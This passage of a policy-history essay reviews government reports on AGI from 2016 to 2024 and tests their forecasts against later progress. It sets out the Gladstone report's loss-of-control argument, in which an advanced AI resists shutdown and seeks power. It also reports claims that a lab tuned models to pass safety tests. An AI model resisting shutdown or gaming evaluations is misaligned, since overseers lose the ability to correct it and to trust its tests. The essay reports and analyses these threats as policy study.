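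Even so, MIRI welcomed the report and called the result "very promising". It singled out the support for research on longer-term capabilities, the discussion of how to monitor progress, and the use of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its approval is surprising, because MIRI was founded out of worry about superintelligence and the report advised the government not to base policy on that worry. But the same-policies argument gave MIRI part of what it wanted, official backing for its kind of research, without requiring anyone to accept its reasons.

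Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was much less satisfied. The committee had mentioned that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) wrote that the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and were trying not to alarm the public, but he offered no evidence.

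Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. This is a good reason to think such machines are possible, but it doesn't imply a date, so it doesn't contradict a forecast about the next twenty years. His more original worry was about inequality. Human brains are roughly similar in intelligence, but artificial ones could differ as much as ships do in size. He expected that if people could buy intelligence and use it to earn more wealth, a few enormous minds would end up in charge, using languages that ordinary people could not follow.

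Hibbard's policy proposal was a more serious challenge to the committee. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He granted that disclosure might help criminals, but answered that respectable firms also hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen had done to cheat on emissions tests. He therefore wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems everywhere, much as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Nobody would pay for that if they expected AI to matter only as much as mobile computing, so the case for this policy does depend on how large an effect one expects AI to have.

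Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, took the opposite view. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the committee "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity. He called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that progress towards AGI would improve in the foreseeable future. He did expect AI to destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, at least at first, and he thought the committee had said too little about how programs could explain their decisions.

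Bundy also noticed that the committee wanted a public debate but had no plan for teaching people the difference between narrow and general AI. Every AI system in use in 2016 was narrow, but he pointed out that every intelligent creature before computers had been general to some degree. It was therefore natural, but wrong, to assume that a program that played world-class Go could at least cope with driving a car. He thought nobody could sensibly debate the dangers of a singularity without understanding this difference.

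### The JASON study for the Pentagon

While OSTP was holding its workshops, the Defense Department put a similar question to JASON, which the Federation of American Scientists (2017) described as a scientific advisory panel. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) followed in January 2017. Its advice did not bind the department.

The department was the keener of the two on AGI. In its instructions to the panel, it wrote that it must develop a science base for general machine intelligence, because existing robots coped badly outside the narrow conditions they were designed for. It then asked four questions. The panel gave discouraging answers to most of them:

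- Had researchers made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way? Generally not, because progress was still specific to each field.
- Could they build elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in open, uncertain settings? Deep learning worked in some of these, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence.
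- Did they understand social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust? No, though the panel saw considerable potential in systems that represent a user's goals and plans.
- Could anyone verify that AI agents would do what people wanted? Methods for this were "at present, immature".

The panel told the department to keep its AGI research modest and put significant support into AI that helps people do their work.

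JASON was also more dismissive than the White House of the larger fears about AI. It wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an "existential threat" from AI "at best uninformed". The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had made such claims. The panel traced the claims to AGI, which it described as a small research area with a public profile out of proportion to its results. Drones and robot sentries had some autonomy, but only in that they could follow complicated rules, and JASON did not regard them as even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

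This was a mostly fair description of the research of 2016, but it didn't address Hawking's claim, which was about what "full artificial intelligence" could do if somebody developed it. The panel's dismissal of the danger is also hard to reconcile with its fourth answer. If nobody can yet verify that an AI agent will behave as intended, the panel's reassurance depends entirely on such agents staying weak.

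The list of people who briefed JASON helps to explain its view. The panel did not avoid the subject of general intelligence. Seven of the seventeen talks had general or human-level intelligence in the title, including one by Stuart Russell of Berkeley on the prospects for general intelligence. But almost all the speakers came from universities and government, and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. The panel found that the most advanced AI research increasingly needed the data and computing power of large organisations, so it had heard rather little from the places where it expected the next advances.

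JASON also wrote that the technologies behind the current "golden age" of AI, mainly deep learning, might affect AGI "only modestly".

### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which, like JASON, could only advise. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was his deputy. The commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

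NSCAI gave its view of AGI in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter on the state of the technology. The commissioners wrote that AI had shown "narrow and deep competencies", which were fundamentally different from human abilities. They based this on the known limits of machine learning. Systems learned one narrow task and generalised poorly to related ones, needed large amounts of human-labelled data, and lacked common sense.

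So far this resembles the 2016 report, but the commissioners were more careful about the future. They warned that forecasting AI is difficult, and noted that five years earlier, when the White House report came out, few people would have predicted programs that write text almost indistinguishable from human prose.

The example also fits poorly with the commission's list of limits. It refers to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a July 2020 paper. Such a model learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. When the final report appeared, a writer for Vox argued that such a model is in one sense the narrowest AI imaginable, since it only predicts a word. But to do that well, the writer added, it had picked up other abilities, such as telling which of two objects is larger.

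The commission was mainly interested in competition with China. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI described a commercial feedback loop in which more data improves a company's algorithms, better results attract more users, and those users supply more data, until a few firms dominate. The commissioners feared that if those firms were Chinese, China's government would gain the power to coerce other countries. They wrote that whoever first turned AI into applications would have the advantage, and that "America must lead the charge". They treated AI as a strategic prize, but they meant AI that already existed or soon would.

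Schmidt and Work also quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know least, and have often lost it by the time they know enough, which counts against a policy of waiting. Vox compared the government's position to that of officials thinking about nuclear weapons in 1930, when there was some evidence that a bomb was possible but no country had a programme to build one. The comparison shows how hard it is to act on a possibility and how quickly one can become real, since the first bombs were ready fifteen years later. However, the writer chose a case in which the feared technology arrived, and many other feared technologies never did.

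Vox considered the report by far the best US government writing on what AI might mean. Vox's main reservation was that the commission thought too much in terms of the United States. If a machine could threaten everyone, it matters less which country builds it first.

### The forecast at its halfway point

The 2016 forecast runs until October 2036. Half of that period has passed, and the forecast may still come true. Even if AGI arrived in 2035, that alone would not prove Holdren and Smith unreasonable, because "very unlikely" things sometimes happen. But readers can already check the reasons behind the forecast.

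The committee's list of milestones is the fairest test because it predates the results. Researchers at the workshops had described three kinds of progress that might show that General AI was approaching.

The clearest case is transfer learning, in which a machine uses what it has learned from one task to learn another faster. The committee's example was a model that is trained to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. OpenAI called its July 2020 paper on GPT-3 "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" because the model could attempt a new task after being shown a few examples, without further training. The widely used chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can do all the tasks the committee described, usually without being shown examples.

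Language models have also met the second milestone, a single method that could handle work which had previously needed several. By 2025 one model could translate, write software, describe a photograph and summarise a contract, which were once separate research fields. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, working from the questions in ordinary English.

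Progress on the remaining milestone, success at broader and less structured tasks, has been mixed. Models now handle many open-ended tasks on a computer, but nobody has convincingly shown the committee's example, a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. The committee's warning against extrapolating from one impressive ability therefore still applies to machines that can win a mathematics medal.

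Of the committee's premises, the "broad chasm", or at least the committee's account of it, has held up worst. The committee thought it infeasible to generalise a single narrow solution, but next-word prediction is a narrow task that has generalised remarkably well. JASON's expectation that deep learning would do little for AGI looks even worse, since every system that people now discuss as a possible forerunner of AGI relies on deep learning. Bundy's claim that there was "no sign" of improvement held for less than four years.

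None of this shows that the remaining gap is small. These systems still make mistakes that a careful person would not, and the committee's definition requires human-level performance across the full range of cognitive tasks. The committee's doubt about an intelligence explosion is a separate matter, because a system's breadth of ability does not show how much it contributes to designing the next one.

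The same-policies argument has held up less well than the forecast. It was advice for the near to medium term, given when AGI seemed far beyond existing systems and officials could expect plenty of notice. Two of the three milestones have since been reached, and the first signs appeared in a research paper that was public by the summer of 2020.

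## Parliaments and advisory bodies in Europe, 2016 to 2024

On 12 October 2016, the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The MPs quoted a warning about highly intelligent machines and noted that people still disagreed about when such machines would come or whether they were possible, but reached no verdict of their own. A White House report published the same day concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

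Members of the European Parliament argued over a sentence stating that AI might surpass the human intellect and, if nobody prepared for this, might endanger the human species. They eventually adopted roughly the first half, about AI surpassing the human intellect, and left out the warning about the danger to the species.

### What the Commons committee heard

The MPs had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but it could not produce one. The committee therefore opened an inquiry in March 2016, the same month that AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The committee received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and sent three members to visit DeepMind.

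At the first hearing, on 24 May, the chair, Nicola Blackwood, mentioned Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and asked how far the technology had advanced. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the reply of Nick Jennings, who spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning. He said that narrow AI was already in everyday use, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away" because it posed an exceedingly difficult problem in science and engineering.

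Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was less sure. He said several surveys had asked AI researchers when machines would reach human level in almost all domains. The average expert gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance that it would happen within the 2020s. He conceded that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they still knew the technology better than outsiders. Blackwood repeated the 10 per cent figure in her next question without the qualification.

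The two answers can be reconciled, because someone can think that general AI will probably take thirty years and still give it a one in ten chance of arriving in the next fourteen. Jennings described what he expected, while Cotton-Barratt described how widely the possible dates were spread. A minister who heard only Jennings would have had no reason to plan for anything before about 2040, but Cotton-Barratt's answer might have led the minister to ask what needed to be ready by 2029.

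The surveys also imply that researchers expected the yearly chance of success to grow over time. If the odds are even by 2045 and the yearly chance is constant from 2016, the probability of arrival during the 2020s is about 19 per cent. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, the probability is about 14 per cent. The surveyed experts gave a still lower figure, although averages of many people's answers do not have to fit any single curve.

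Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether the public feared that researchers were creating something "we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, who chaired the body that brings together Britain's research councils, replied that driverless cars on trial in California had fewer accidents than ordinary ones. Dowd was not satisfied, and he had a point. He had asked about losing control, and Nelson had answered about the reliability of cars that still go where their passengers want.

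Dowd then asked how anyone could check a system that keeps learning after its release. Jennings said that engineers could now prove certain things about fixed software, if they were willing to pay for the work, but that scientists still had no general method for systems that adapt. His reassurance about general AI therefore depended on its being far off, as did the JASON panel's eight months later.

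Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and advised the MPs not to attempt any. But because rules tend to stay in place once made, he wanted the rules for today's systems to remain workable after "quite radical improvements" in their capabilities.

This requires few resources and no view about dates, but it is harder to follow than it looks. For example, a rule that a person must approve every important decision a machine makes works as long as the person can tell a good decision from a bad one. AlphaGo won one of its games against Lee after playing a move so unusual that the commentators assumed the program had malfunctioned. A human supervisor would probably have vetoed that move. After a few such experiences, the same supervisor would probably approve everything, and the rule would remain in force but have no effect.

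### A commission instead of a verdict

The MPs concluded that it was "too soon" for rules covering the whole field, but that careful scrutiny of its ethical, legal and social effects had to begin at once. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for the use of AI and advise the government on any regulation required "on limits to its progression".

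That last phrase is the closest the committee's recommendations come to superintelligence. It could mean a legal limit on how capable machines may become, or only restrictions on where people may use them. The committee did not explain which. None of the eight conclusions and recommendations mentions general AI.

Two witnesses who disagreed about when general AI might arrive both supported the idea of a commission. Cotton-Barratt's institute and three like-minded organisations had proposed one modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Jennings, who thought general AI was a long way off, also praised the Warnock inquiry. He contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified plants, where he thought the public had become involved too late. Their agreement roughly fits the White House committee's argument that officials could choose sensible policies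 without first agreeing about superintelligence.

The MPs also gave no verdict for the simpler reason that nobody had asked them to judge a long-range forecast. They had invited evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Five members attended the meeting that approved the report, and they agreed to all 99 paragraphs.

Tania Mathias, who had taken over as interim chair, was less neutral when she presented the report to the press. According to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), she said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*. This was true, but the comparison makes the question sound like science fiction. In the report, she and her colleagues had quoted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction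 might be "our worst mistake ever".

The committee's description of what AI could not do is now more out of date than its recommendations. The MPs wrote that translation programs struggled with syntax and did not understand what they were translating, and that the general AI needed for real understanding did not yet exist. The chatbots of 2026 rarely struggle with syntax. People still dispute whether they understand a text, and the committee gave no test that would settle the question. Either good translation never required general AI, or engineers have since built some part of general AI without a clear point at which anyone could say they had done so.

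### The European Parliament's sentence

In January 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on the law of robots. Its rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, the member who drafts the text on the committee's behalf. On 31 May 2016, her *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed a resolution with a recital about superhuman AI. Recitals are the "whereas" clauses in which Parliament gives its reasons, and the numbered paragraphs after them contain its requests.

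The reasoning in Delvaux's recital runs as follows:

1. Within a few decades, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity.
2. If people have not prepared for this, they may find it hard to control what they have made.
3. They might then no longer be in charge of their own destiny.
4. They might also be unable to ensure the survival of the species.

She hedged nearly every step, using "a possibility", "could" twice, "if not prepared for" and "perhaps" in a single sentence. She claimed only that one possible event could lead to another, and did not predict disaster. Even so, the sentence was startling in a draft about insurance and liability for accidents.

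Delvaux wrote about the distant future in several places, including this recital. Five recitals earlier, she wrote that robotics and AI had the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. She also referred to a time, "if ever", when robots might become self-aware.

Members of the committee proposed five changes to the recital in October 2016. The European Parliament published them side by side with the original.

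| Member | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the whole recital |
| Axel Voss | Keep the claim that AI could surpass people within a few decades, and delete everything about control and survival |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Replace "if not prepared for" with "if not closely monitored", and place the danger "at some future point" |
| Notis Marias | Say that AI could surpass people "to some degree" |
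| Mady Delvaux | Replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" |

Voss's cut left the English version of his amendment breaking off after the words "in a manner". Delvaux's amendment is more surprising, because she was weakening a date she had chosen five months earlier. None of the five amendments came with stated reasons. Marias also wanted a separate recital noting that scholars such as Hawking had objected to the development of artificial intelligence.

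The committee sent its text, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), to the full chamber on 27 January 2017, and Parliament voted on 16 February. In the adopted version, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the recital states only that there is a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This wording combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's later date. The adopted version also omits the recital on Hawking.

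The shorter sentence is safer but odd, because a recital is supposed to give a reason for something. Delvaux's version gave a reason to prepare by describing what might happen if nobody did. In the final version, Parliament accepted that machines might one day become more intelligent than people but drew no conclusion from this. It also removed the only date, so no future event can prove the statement wrong.

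### What Parliament added elsewhere

Members of Parliament seem to have been removing speculation in general, both optimistic and alarming. They also cut the promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" and the reference to self-aware robots. This pattern does not suggest that Parliament was afraid to discuss the danger, or that it investigated the danger and found none.

Parliament also strengthened the requests in Delvaux's draft. The draft had asked for research programmes with a way of checking the results in the short term, but Parliament asked for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and for a public debate on the consequences as soon as possible. It also added to the draft's general principles a requirement that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". The final resolution therefore calls for more precaution than the draft, but contains less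 explanation of what the precaution is for.

The principle of control at all times is also imprecise. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against certain weapons, had explained the difficulty to the British MPs in 2016. A soldier may choose one object for a weapon to strike, choose a type of object within a small area, or send the weapon over a large area for a long time with a broad list of possible targets. A person has some kind of control in all three cases, but in the last one the commander can't predict where the weapon will strike. Article 36 therefore called for "meaningful" human control and wanted governments to negotiate what "meaningful" should cover. Parliament did not specify what its principle covered. Applying it to a machine cleverer than its operators would require the kind of guarantee that Jennings had said nobody yet knew how to give.

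Delvaux had asked the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, for legislation on developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. The Commission was to propose an update if robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. An event "a few decades" away was therefore outside the planned law's scope, and the recital served little legal purpose even before members shortened it.

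That period began to run out in 2026, and AI has not developed as Parliament imagined. Parliament wanted a common definition of a smart robot that included "at least a minor physical support", meaning some sort of body. The systems that have since revived the debate about superintelligence are programs that run in data centres and have no body in that sense. The recital covers them because it is about AI in general, but many of the measures Parliament requested, such as a register of advanced robots, would not have covered them.

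The resolution has a higher standing than a committee report because the whole chamber adopted it. The majority was more than three to one, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. But the resolution was a request to the Commission and made no law.

### Advice on fear and fiction

While members were amending the draft, the Legal Affairs Committee received a study it had commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois in France. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016) carried the usual disclaimer that the opinions in it were hers. It gave two pieces of advice that were in tension.

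She first warned the committee against the phrase "smart robot". Engineers use it for any robot that can sense its surroundings and adapt to them, such as a factory arm with a camera, but she thought it would frighten Europeans. She traced this fear to old stories such as the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and to the nineteenth- and twentieth-century novels that retold them. The Japanese, by contrast, had grown up with the friendly robot hero Astro Boy and the Shinto belief that everything has a soul. South Korea had passed a law to promote "intelligent robots".

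The stories Europeans grew up with may well explain why they are nervous about robots, but those stories have no bearing on whether the fear is justified. Likewise, growing up with Astro Boy is no evidence that robots are safe.

Nevejans seems to have seen this, since she went on to write that the fear was no longer confined to myth. Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk had warned in 2014 and 2015 that AI might turn against humanity, and she thought these warnings had revived the old fears "not without justification". She called Delvaux's point that people must keep control of their creations worth repeating. She also cited Bill Joy's warning about robots and human extinction, but dated it to 2007, seven years after he published it.

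Delvaux had asked whether robots should have their own legal status, so that a machine could itself be responsible for damage. Nevejans was firmer on this point, and told the committee to resist any legal personality "based on science fiction". Films and novels can mislead legislators into dreading machines, but also into treating a machine as a person with duties, which would relieve its manufacturer of some responsibility.

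Parliament did nearly the opposite of what she had advised on the two points that concern superintelligence. It kept the word "smart", which she thought needlessly alarming, and dropped the passage about losing control of a superior intelligence, though she saw a reason for that concern. It did take her advice on robot consciousness, which she had said the draft was wrong to mention.

### A demystified AI in France

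The French parliament took up the subject in the same months. OPECST, the office in which deputies and senators jointly assess science and technology, unanimously adopted a report on 14 March 2017. Its two rapporteurs came from opposing parties. The Senate's economic affairs committee had requested the study on 29 February 2016 (de Ganay and Gillot, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, 2017). OPECST also produced an English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

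The questions reflect the origin of the request. The office asked what opportunities and risks were emerging, whether France and Europe were well placed in a world race, how public and private research should divide the work, and where to invest. It also asked which ethical and legal principles should guide the technology, and whether regulation should be national, European or international. Superintelligence would fit only under "risks", if anywhere. Strategic advantage had its own question, but it meant a strong national industry in the AI of 2017.

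Officials can demystify AI, as the French title proposes, only if they already have a fairly good idea of what it can become. Their main task is then to explain it to a confused public. The British MPs also wanted a better-informed public, but they asked for a permanent body to keep examining "potential developments", which makes sense only if the experts may be wrong or the facts may change.

In 2017 the two approaches led to similar advice, since hardly anyone in office expected general AI soon. They lead to different advice when the technology develops in ways people didn't expect. From an explanation of AI written in 2017, the public would have learned that each system did one job. That was correct at the time, but anyone who still relied on it in 2024 would have been badly misinformed.

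The House of Lords also appointed a committee on AI, which reported in 2018. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* complained that the peers had set human-level machines aside as a distraction from "real opportunities and risks". It cited a survey in which researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years.

The survey is weaker support for the criticism than the critic supposed. A 50 per cent chance over 45 years would not persuade many committees to change their plans for the next five. But if the yearly chance is constant, this implies about a 14 per cent chance within ten years, which is too high to call a distraction. The critic accepted that the Lords might have been leaving the subject for another report.

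### After language models

By 2024 the French office, OPECST, had to return to the subject. The governing bureaus of both chambers, at the initiative of their presidents, had made a rare joint request for a new report. At the meeting that examined it, OPECST heard that the report would extend the 2017 work because AI was constantly evolving. The report covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, and focused on the large language models behind chatbots.

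With these models, the distinction between narrow and general AI that the White House and the Commons committee had both relied on no longer held. The question of how far such systems might go now partly concerned products already on sale, and their makers kept releasing more capable versions. A committee could still judge superintelligence unlikely, but it could no longer argue simply that current systems were limited to narrow tasks.

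The discussion of who should make the rules also changed. In 2017 the office asked whether regulation should be national, European or international. Seven years later, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin analysed about ten projects for the global governance of AI and compared France's strategy with those of nearly twenty other places. They made 18 recommendations, including five for France to support at the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They also opened with a history of AI that covers its strong presence in science fiction, which suggests they still saw a need to demystify the subject.

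## Studies and commissions for the US government, 2022 to 2024

Three people at a small private company wrote a 2024 report that warned of an "extinction-level threat" from AI. They stated on the first page that the views were not the US State Department's, but a news item on the website of WIOD, a Miami radio station, credited the department with compiling the report (*State Dept*, 2024). Two other American documents of 2024 caused similar confusion. An advisory commission made the proposal that The Decoder attributed to Congress in its headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, wrote the assessment of dangers to civilisation that Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, said the Department of Homeland Security had published.

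The State Department report and the RAND assessment are commissioned studies, and the Manhattan Project proposal is an advisory body's recommendation. None of them committed the government to anything. Still, officials and legislators had now asked for advice on a subject that the White House in 2016 thought should have little effect on policy.

### A contract for Gladstone AI

The State Department's report grew out of briefings that the founders of Gladstone AI began giving the US government in 2021. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, founded the company with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials often agreed with the brothers that the risks were significant, but told them that another team or department was responsible. In late 2021 the brothers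 found a bureau that accepted responsibility, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose staff already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract in November. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* described Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the year before.

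Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) delivered the 247-page *Defense in Depth* on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. They wrote that the work had taken thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of large cloud companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies.

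They defined AGI as a system that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant domain, for example by making long-term plans that are likely to work in the real world. This is a higher standard than matching a person, and it comes close to superintelligence. Their statement that the leading companies expected AGI "by the end of this decade or earlier" therefore attributed a bolder forecast to those companies than many readers would have realised.

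### Weaponisation and loss of control

The report described two kinds of danger. One was weaponisation, in which people use AI to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or directing a swarm of drones. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* quoted the report's example of a user who types a one-line order for an untraceable attack on the North American electricity grid and gets a plan that works. The argument assumes only that AI gives attackers skills they lack and helps defenders less than it helps attackers, so it applies even without superintelligence or AI that acts against its users' instructions.

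Loss of control is the more contested half. The authors' case for it has roughly these steps:

1. An AI system with a goal can't achieve it after people have turned the system off.
2. A sufficiently advanced system will therefore act to prevent them from turning it off, and may also seek power for the same reason.
3. With the training methods of 2024, nobody could be sure of building such a system without this behaviour.
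4. Competition rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, and gives them no immediate reward for solving the third problem first.

The first step is almost a truism. The second is harder to establish because it assumes training produces a system that pursues a goal consistently, even in situations its makers did not foresee. The study cited "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An optimal policy is the best possible plan for a given goal, whereas a trained system has only learned behaviour that did well in training. The paper gives a reason to expect the problem in very capable systems, but it cannot show at what level of ability the problem would appear.

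The report acknowledged this weakness. In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg (2024), who read the full document, quoted its admission that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously. The report added that there was also no such evidence that it would behave safely, and that its own analysis relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. This lack of evidence doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely, but it does undermine any claim to know that the danger is negligible. The report also argued that an irreversible loss calls for a wide margin of safety.

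### Limits on training

Harris and his co-authors proposed a sequence of measures. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to monitor AI, impose interim safeguards and control the supply of advanced chips. Congress would later create a licensing agency and liability rules, with emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Diplomats would then try to extend the arrangement through an international agency.

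The report's most drastic proposal was for Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, which the new agency would set. Above a second, lower threshold, companies would need permission to train and release a model. The report suggested, as an example, setting the upper limit just above what OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had needed. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. The report also called for the authorities to consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

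To choose the figures, they used the idea of an "AI breakout timeline", which resembles the breakout time in nuclear arms control, the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. If C is the number of operations the training requires, n the number of chips, and s the useful operations each chip performs per second, then

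breakout time = C / (n × s).

The illustrative rules aimed to make training a model like GPT-4 take an untrusted actor at least eighteen months, under worst-case assumptions. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds. For example, if training took 2 × 10^25 operations and a good chip performed 4 × 10^14 a second, regulators would have to keep the actor below roughly 1,060 chips.

The White House committee's 2016 advice depended on the government getting enough notice. A breakout limit is meant to guarantee that notice. Under the proposal, regulators would adjust the limit to the time that emergency planners need.

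Its weakness is that C falls as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If C halves every year, the same 1,060 chips will reach that ability in nine months after one year and in about ten weeks after three. To restore the eighteen months, regulators would then have to lower the ceiling to about 130 chips, which is far harder to police. Gladstone conceded that limits on computing power might one day become impractical for this reason. It suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of efficiency research, but admitted that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

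Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed the report in detail in *On the Gladstone Report*. He supported much of its structure but thought the thresholds too strict, and took the report's statement that most AI work is harmless as a reason to set them higher. A co-author of the report replied that every figure was an example, because any firm number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat a printed number as a proposal anyway. One commenter defended low limits, arguing that regulators almost never tighten a threshold later and so have to allow for future efficiency gains at the start. Another pointed out that a legal cap would push researchers to make training more efficient.

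Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. The government's policy at the time was to demand more information from developers who used more than a certain amount of computing power, and Allen expected no change without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on open models would move their developers to Europe.

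### The anonymous witnesses

Much of the attention went to what employees of AI companies had told Gladstone in private. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported several of their claims. One employee described a lax approach to safety that stemmed from not wanting to slow the work down. Another thought their company could not contain an AGI, though the company expected to build one soon. Technical staff at several companies doubted that their security would stop a determined thief from stealing a model. Another source accused one company of tuning its models to pass safety tests, which is possible if the developer knows the questions beforehand.

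The report named neither the speakers nor their employers, so no outsider could check the stories or ask the right company for an answer. Jeremie Harris replied that many of the speakers expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. That is a good reason for anonymity, but it doesn't make the testimony easier to verify. Google DeepMind answered in general terms, telling The Washington Times (2024) that safety had always been a core part of its work.

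The engineers' testimony is much better evidence of conditions inside their companies, such as who can copy the files and whether managers dismissed warnings, than of how a machine that nobody has built would behave. The sample was also skewed. Harris described his firm as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who were not convinced that their employers would avoid catastrophe, and researchers without such worries had less reason to contact it.

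The report's thinnest evidence was a set of estimates from experts at the leading companies, who put the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. The report described these estimates as informal and probably biased. Edouard Harris later wrote that they came from only "5-10" people, that the 20 per cent was something of an outlier, and that those who worked on the most advanced systems had given the higher numbers.

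No such incident happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the true chance had been 20 per cent, four years out of five would have passed without one. Someone who began the year with even odds between "20 per cent" and "no risk at all" should still have given the 20 per cent estimate a 44 per cent chance at the end of it, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.44. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz read it as being about catastrophe rather than extinction. He thought the lower figure reasonable if a thousand deaths would count, though deaths on that scale, while irreversible, are hardly global.

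Krietzberg reported harsher objections to the whole approach. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the White House on technology, had said the year before that there was "no science" in claims of extinction risk, and wanted officials to deal with the harms that AI was already causing. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw plenty of hype and expected AGI to be a long way off, but he liked several of the proposals, especially better protection for the supply chain. These views are compatible, because a stolen model is a problem for its owner and the government whether or not it is a step towards AGI.

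Gladstone itself noted that AI companies may have reasons to exaggerate how close they are to AGI. Critics had some grounds to ask about Gladstone's interests too, because Beall left the firm and launched a political fund for AI safety on the day the report came out, although this doesn't affect whether the report's claims are true.

A State Department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the study, but stressed that the study did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass a bipartisan law. The department did not answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list of monitored risks.

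Gladstone AI had an audience inside the government. In a later company press release, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at Homeland Security, credited Gladstone with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI before ChatGPT appeared. Gladstone chose which testimonial to publish, but Bunnell was in a position to know.

### Congress asks about catastrophe

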